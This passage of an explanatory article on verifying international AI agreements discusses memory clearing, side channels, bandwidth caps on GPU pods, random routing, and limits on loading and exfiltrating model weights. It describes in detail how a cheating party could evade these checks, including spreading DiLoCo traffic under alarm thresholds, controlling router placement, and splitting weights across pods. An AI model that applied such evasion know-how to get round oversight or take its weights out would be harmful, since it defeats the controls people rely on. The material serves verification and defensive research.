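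samdorey extrapolates from tests on Nvidia's H200 chips that filling the memory in one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Adding 15 TB of disks could extend this to more than a day, because disks slow down when writing continuously. A drive advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged about 160 in the test. If the Verifier cleared the memory once a week, the cluster would lose 0.4 percent of its time without the disks and at least 14 percent with them. Amodo is therefore considering data centers that keep the disks separate from the chips.

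The check leaves a little memory uncleared because the machine needs basic software to run the check. Amodo hopes to keep this below 1 GiB (about 1.07 GB), which is too little for a frontier model but enough for a LoRA adapter or a set of keys. The experiments haven't covered network switches, which also have memory. As far as Cankaya knows, no one has shown that response times measured over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

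Clearing memory works best if the Prover can't quickly refill it. If smuggled photos can restore a model in less than eight hours, a weekly check does little to slow the Prover down. The Verifier would have to check more often or restrict what comes in.

### No other way in or out

This assumes that the gateway is the only connection between the cluster and the outside world. A hidden radio or an extra optical fibre would bypass it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which Cankaya also wrote, surveys such routes, including sound and signals in power lines or cooling pipes. It is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested its proposed defences as a complete system.

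The survey accepts leaks of a few kilobits per second, because stopping all leakage would cost much more. At 5 kbit/s, a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to smuggle in or out. Cankaya combines shielding, jammers and sensors, and estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent as much as the cluster. This figure doesn't include guards or inspectors.

He also assumes that the Prover wants to avoid getting caught and losing the benefits of the agreement. Unlike a spy, who needs to steal a secret only once, the Prover has to evade every check. Each additional sensor or unannounced inspection therefore makes cheating riskier, even if the Prover can defeat it most of the time.

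Guards and cameras have to constantly watch the site's outer fence, the gateway's cables, and everyone who enters the building and handles equipment. MIRI suggests inspection teams from several organizations, whose members can also watch one another. Cankaya proposes random checks of the splitters and other simple optical parts, with spares on hand so that inspectors can take a part to a laboratory at any time.

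Inspectors can examine most of the pods from the outside and measure whether their shielding leaks. To find an undeclared disk or a hidden transmitter inside a server, they have to open it, which interrupts its work. The sampling formula applies here too, but each check is far more burdensome than challenging a hash. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs with eight per server has 25,000 servers. If 0.1 percent of them, or 25, contained hidden devices, inspectors would have to open about 3,000 servers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 25, even if they never missed a device in a server they opened.

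A device built into an ordinary component would be easy to overlook. X-rays can reveal differences from a known-good part, and a laboratory can take a few components apart completely. Cankaya isn't sure whether even this would expose the best work of a state's intelligence service. He thinks it would still deter some attempts, because the Prover can't know what the laboratory would miss.

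## Bandwidth limits around groups of chips to block training

An agreement might allow a company to keep serving its current AI models but forbid it to train larger ones. The recording gateway can check such a rule only with the help of an auditing cluster that both sides trust. An interconnect limit is a simpler control that divides the data center into pods and caps the traffic between each pod and everything outside it. The cap is high enough for prompts and answers but low enough to make training across many pods extremely slow. Like an egress cap, it also works on encrypted traffic.

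The idea comes from export policy. In a RAND paper summarized in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to build usage limits into AI chips that export controls would otherwise cover. One was the "fixed set", a small group of chips that are tightly networked and can't easily be networked with others. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also suggests selling chips in fixed sets and using bandwidth bottlenecks to prevent unauthorized training.

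*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes moving the limit from the chips to the network equipment, so that it also works with chips companies already own. Inspectors could check the equipment through visits and cameras, without seeing the Prover's code, weights or data. Cankaya and colleagues built on this proposal, among others, but placed their gateway at the whole cluster's outside connection instead of at each pod.

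### Gradients and tokens

In data parallelism, the most common way to spread training over many machines, each pod trains a full copy of the model on a different part of the data. After every step, the pods average their gradients, which are numbers showing how each parameter should change, so that their copies stay identical. Each pod therefore sends and receives about a model's worth of data every few seconds. Pods that only answer prompts don't need to exchange data with each other.

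Scher and Thiergart calculate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, on pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. At two bytes per gradient, a full set is about 810 GB, and a training step takes 6.2 seconds:

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction

A pod of the same size serving the model reads about 40,000 tokens a second and writes about 8,000. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kB/s inbound and 17 kB/s outbound. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much inbound bandwidth.

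Low-communication training reduces this gap. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each pod trains separately for perhaps 100 or 500 steps before the pods average their accumulated changes. Scher and Thiergart cite tests in which averaging every 500 steps worked about as well as ordinary training for a model with 150 million parameters, while averaging every 125 steps gave slightly worse results for one with 1.1 billion. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart assume that a Prover could combine a hundredfold reduction from less frequent averaging with another from compression, which would lower the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 MB/s per pod. They suggest a cap of 125 kB/s, or 1 Mbit/s, in each direction to slow even this training about a hundredfold.

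The proposed cap is only about 1.5 times the inbound traffic of text inference, which leaves little room for error. The proposal presents the cap as an illustration. Its estimates for low-communication training date from 2024, and later methods need less bandwidth.

A Prover could also put different layers of the model on different pods, which is called pipeline parallelism. The pods then exchange activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. If one pod sends the next 5,000 two-byte numbers per token, a 1 Mbit/s cap lets through 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the activations a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250 tokens a second, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama's training.

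### MIRI's test on four chips

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Scher of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, tried the mechanism on real hardware. They rented two servers connected by a 100 Gbit/s link, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and installed a program on each server that reported its traffic every 15 seconds.

| Work on the two servers | Traffic between them |
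|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Text inference | about 10 kB/s |

The training runs used two small models, one of them a mixture-of-experts model. Based on the results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB/s, or 8 Mbit/s. Video generation also stayed below this limit, because each five-second clip took a lot of computing. This partly answers Scher and Thiergart's concern that an interconnect limit might rule out images and video.

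However, the image test handled only one request every two seconds. At twice that rate, the traffic could exceed the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use a second alarm for traffic above 2 GB in an hour. Image generation at 700 kB/s would trigger it, since it produces 2.5 GB in an hour.

The low-communication run used DiLoCo to train an 8-billion-parameter model, exchanging changes only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts were still far above the limit and triggered the alarm. A Prover that knew the thresholds could avoid such bursts by sending the same 100 GB slowly over just over 50 hours.

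Sarbakysh and Moskvin also say that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would keep forbidden training runs from finishing in a reasonable time, though they report no run under an enforced cap. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 116 days to send, but the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take only 28 hours. Without the cap, the ordinary run would have taken about 83 minutes if its traffic averaged 2 GB/s. On that estimate, the cap slows low-communication training about twentyfold, well short of the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart aimed for. Compressing the changes would reduce the slowdown further.

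The test had other limitations. Commercial services spread large models over dozens of chips, which may need much more traffic between servers. The connections between chips within each server were also about 20 times slower than in typical training clusters. The monitoring program covered only the main network and the links inside each server, so it would have missed traffic on a management network. It also ran on machines that the Prover would control, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable".

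The tests didn't cover reinforcement learning or LoRA, and both could probably get past the limit. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, which can happen inside separate pods. A 200 MB LoRA adapter would cross a 1 MB/s link in 200 seconds, so pods could exchange updates many times a day. An agreement that forbids these kinds of training needs other checks.

### Lucid Computing's rack-sized pods

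Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a more detailed design, in which each pod would be a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. A rack can serve a model with 6 trillion parameters, which Lucid takes as the current frontier size. A limiter would cap the rack's traffic at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

Lucid derived the cap from the busiest legitimate use. A rack can read at most about 450,000 tokens a second, which is 5 to 6 MB/s of text including overhead. Prompts with many images could raise this to 60 MB/s, so the cap is at least twice what legitimate use needs. At about 1.7 MB/s per chip, it is far looser than Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 kB/s per chip.

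Lucid partly compensates for this with a router that assigns each request to a random pod. Pods can't contact one another directly, and each router serves at least 100 of them. An outside machine can easily collect a pod's output, but it can't choose which pod receives a message. This hampers pipeline training, because activations are useful only to a pod that holds the next layers.

Suppose the Prover wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the frontier model. At 8 bytes per parameter, training it needs 480 TB of memory. A rack has 30.5 TB, so the Prover has to spread the model over 16 racks. Each token then crosses 15 boundaries on the way forward and 15 on the way back. At each crossing, it takes up 32,768 bytes, or 8,192 if the Prover can compress activations fourfold. Only one rack in 16 holds the right layers, so the Prover has to send about 16 copies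 of each message before one arrives where it is useful. Without the cap, a rack could process 12,000 tokens a second. The slowdown is therefore

(12,000 × 30 × 8,192 × 16) / 125,000,000 ≈ 380

Lucid, a company developing the system, claims a minimum of about 350, based on an analysis generated by Anthropic's Claude. Lucid has not yet built the design or had anyone attack it, though it plans a prototype for that purpose.

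The analysis's summary supports a weaker claim, a slowdown by a factor of at least 100, because the factor would fall to 140 if the Prover could compress activations eightfold and use an unusually narrow model. It would fall to about 25 if the Prover could decide which pods are behind which router, because the Prover could then put all the racks with the same layers behind one router, and every message would reach a suitable rack on the first try.

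The analysis uses a reference training run that would take one rack 110 years without bandwidth limits. A Prover with 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs, would need four years if the limits slowed training by a factor of 370, a year and a half at a factor of 140, and just over three months at a factor of 25. Auditors therefore have to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, the Prover would have to move 14 to 30 TB of weights and optimizer statistics into each rack to restore its arrangement, which would take 30 to 70 hours under the bandwidth cap.

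The slowdown also depends on the size of the forbidden model. If that model is only twice as large as the frontier model, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 94, assuming the same width and proportionally less computing per token.

### Training models that fit inside a pod

Neither the cap nor the router slows training within a single rack. A rack working alone for a year could complete only about 1 percent of the reference run, but the Prover might combine many racks through DiLoCo if each can hold a full copy of the model.

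Llama 3.1 405B would need about 3.2 TB of memory for training by Lucid's rule, so it fits easily. At one byte per parameter, a full set of changes is 405 GB and takes 54 minutes to cross a 1 Gbit/s link. In that time, a rack working at the speed Lucid assumes could process about 380 million tokens, or 380 training steps of a million tokens each. DiLoCo researchers have tested exchanges every 100 to 500 steps, so the racks could exchange their changes in the background and lose little time.

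Random routing hardly helps here, because every rack needs the same averaged changes. It doesn't matter which rack receives a piece first, and each rack could fill in what it missed from repair packets like those used with data diodes. Lucid limits its main claim to models larger than the current frontier, but it also says the cap and router would keep smaller runs from using many pods efficiently. This calculation suggests otherwise, provided DiLoCo works at that size. According to Lucid, the largest public DiLoCo runs trained models with only about 10 billion parameters.

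Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mbit/s, the same exchange would take 37 days. A Verifier that is worried about models of this size therefore needs a much stricter cap than Lucid's. Such models may eventually become a concern, since better algorithms can let smaller training runs produce dangerous models.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objects more broadly that checking only how much computing goes to training and how much to inference is too coarse to stop covert AI development. An interconnect limit also can't show which model a pod is serving. Lucid presents its design as a first phase that countries could introduce quickly, before a system that recomputes samples of the work. The limit doesn't require exact replay, access to weights or a trusted auditing cluster, which are the hardest parts of such a system to provide.

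### Running tools outside the pod

Lucid calls its requirements for how companies run their models the most burdensome part of the design. Each pod may only receive requests and return answers. If an agent needs to search the web or run a program, the pod includes a short, structured tool request in its encrypted answer. Software outside the pod carries out the action and submits the result as a new request, which the router sends to another random pod.

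The pod never connects to the internet, but the owner still has to restrict where the software outside the pod can connect. The tools also need ordinary computers outside the pods. Any AI chips there must have their own bandwidth limit, or the Prover could train models on them.

Random routing increases the computation needed to run agents. Servers normally save their work on the earlier part of a conversation and reuse it when the next message arrives. With 100 pods behind a router, the next message has only a 1 percent chance of reaching the pod with the saved work. An agent with 20,000 tokens of context that makes 30 tool calls would submit at least 600,000 tokens in total, and the pods would have to process nearly all of them from scratch. The text is only 2.4 MB, so the bandwidth cap isn't the problem. Lucid allows for this repetition in its bandwidth estimate but says the effect on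 performance needs more research.

In Lucid's view, a company that only serves finished models could adapt fairly easily. Researchers who install packages as they go, debug programs interactively or fine-tune models would have to move much of this work out of the pods.

### Enforcing the limit against the owner

A Verifier needs a limiter that the Prover can't reprogram. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that Amodo, the firm behind the memory-clearing tests, has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray in a rack. It uses a DPU, a programmable network card with its own processor, which can keep enforcing a limit even if someone else controls the server's main software. The counters in the MIRI test couldn't do this.

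Sarbakysh and Moskvin see Amodo's success as evidence that interconnect limits are practical, but their brief account contains no speeds or attack results. A limiter on the network card also doesn't restrict other connections. In Nvidia's rack systems, a separate network called NVLink connects GPUs in different trays, so inspectors would have to confirm that its cables don't lead to another pod. And because a DPU runs software, the two sides would have to agree on who can update it.

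In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo tested the same kind of card for hashing traffic. If one card could do both jobs, a data center might start with a bandwidth limit and add a traffic record later. Few people are working on this. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton, who runs Amodo, estimates that AI verification has only about 15 full-time engineers worldwide. He is arguing for more government support, so he has an interest in describing the field as neglected.

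Lucid suggests that each side could build its own limiter, with both installed on the same cable. The lower limit then applies, so the Prover can't raise the cap by tampering with its own device. This is much simpler than the cross-checks in the recording gateway, because the two devices don't have to agree on what the traffic contains.

The pods also have to be isolated from one another. Scher and Thiergart point out that a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone (about 500 Mbit/s) might be enough for a distributed training run, and they suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Lucid would add cameras, locked server enclosures and random inspections. These measures won't delay a country for long if it openly leaves the agreement, because it can reconnect the pods with fast cables. Scher and Thiergart consider this ease of reversal both a benefit and a limitation.

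### Separate caps for each direction

A symmetric cap that blocks training doesn't protect the weights. At 1 Gbit/s, loading the 6 TB model into a pod takes

(6 × 10¹² bytes × 8) / 10⁹ bits per second = 48,000 seconds

or about 13 hours, and a thief could send it out in the same time. Scher and Thiergart make a similar point about a transfer of ten hours. Such a delay can ruin a training run, which has to exchange data again and again, but a thief needs only one copy.

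A thief who controlled 100 pods, each capped at 1 Gbit/s, could move 6 TB out in eight minutes by sending a different part from each pod.

Scher and Thiergart recommend setting the inbound and outbound limits separately. Lucid estimates that a busy rack sends out 1 to 2 MB/s of text, including overhead, which is far below the 125 MB/s cap and leaves room for a lower outbound limit. Racks that return embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text, need about 10 MB/s. The table shows what lower outbound caps would achieve. Its last two rows assume that a gateway outside the pods adds the overhead and decompresses the answers.

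| Outbound traffic the cap allows | Cap per pod | 6 TB from one pod | 6 TB from 100 pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid's symmetric cap | 125 MB/s | 13 hours | 8 minutes |
| Embeddings | 10 MB/s | 7 days | 1.7 hours |
| Text with overhead | 2 MB/s | 35 days | 8 hours |
| Bare token numbers | 0.2 MB/s | 11 months | 3.5 days |
| Text compressed to a tenth | 0.02 MB/s | 9.5 years | 35 days |

An owner that fears theft can also cap bandwidth at the cluster's edge. This helps if the pods aren't all busy at once, because the cluster cap can then be lower than the sum of the pod caps.

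A lower outbound cap also slows down training, even if the inbound cap stays the same. Anything that one pod receives from another must first leave a pod, so the slower direction sets the pace. For the 60-trillion-parameter model, an outbound cap of 2 MB/s gives a slowdown of

(12,000 × 30 × 8,192) / 2,000,000 ≈ 1,500

This is about four times what Lucid's calculation gives for its symmetric cap with random routing. The factor of 16 is missing because each message has to leave its pod only once, and a machine outside the pod can then copy it. The result therefore doesn't depend on the router. At 10 MB/s, the slowdown would still be about 300-fold.

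The lower cap would also make it harder to train a smaller model with DiLoCo. Sending 405 GB of changes out of a rack at 2 MB/s takes 56 hours. If the racks exchange changes every 500 steps of a million tokens each, they compute for only 70 minutes between exchanges, so the run becomes about 48 times slower. The cap affects reinforcement learning and LoRA less, because they can work with much smaller transfers.

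Pods with low outbound caps can't serve every product. Generating images and video would need pods with higher caps and closer supervision, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. Low-cap pods could still accept images in prompts, since these only add to inbound traffic.

### Getting a model into the pods

A bandwidth limit high enough for prompts is usually too low for loading a model. In the MIRI test, loading the weights onto the chips exceeded the 1 MB/s limit before any inference began. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 39 hours to load at that speed. Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mbit/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days, so they consider the cap unusable without an exception.

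One proposal is a physical switch that gives a pod a fast connection once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, 6 TB would arrive in two minutes. If the switch opened both directions, a thief could take the model just as quickly. The Prover could also use each opening to exchange training updates, about 30 times in 60 days. That is probably too rare for ordinary training or DiLoCo, but the Verifier can avoid relying on this by having the switch open only the inbound direction.

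Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention limiting total traffic over a longer period instead. An allowance of 6 TB a week would average about 10 MB/s and let a company replace its model weekly. This needs no inspector at the switch. But if the allowance covered both directions, it would also let one complete copy of the weights out every week. Even an inbound-only allowance doesn't control what comes in, so the Prover could use it to bring in an undeclared model.

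Their strictest option is to send the weights first to a server that the Verifier trusts. The server confirms that the agreement permits the file before passing it on to the pods. If both sides have already approved the model, the server may only need to compare the file's hash with the approved one. Of these exceptions, only the trusted server controls which model enters. But the server holds a complete copy of the weights, so the Prover has to trust it not to leak them, and it needs its own strict outbound limit.

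Fast loading also has to work without a fast return path. Ordinary TCP acknowledgements amount to about 1.4 percent of the inbound volume, so an outbound cap of 2 MB/s would limit a TCP download to about 1.2 Gbit/s. To load at 400 Gbit/s, the server needs a one-way protocol with repair packets, or acknowledgements that each cover much more data. With the one-way protocol, it could send the file through a data diode, which would also stop the pods from using the fast link to send anything out.

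New versions of a model are harder to approve than old ones because their hashes aren't on the list yet. The Prover might claim that a new file is a fine-tuned version of its model when it contains the combined result of secret training in the pods. The Verifier could limit how often the Prover may submit new versions, or ask to see how it made them. But to produce such a file, the Prover would first have to send each pod's changes out through the outbound cap. At 2 MB/s, a full set of changes to a 6-trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 35 days to leave a pod.
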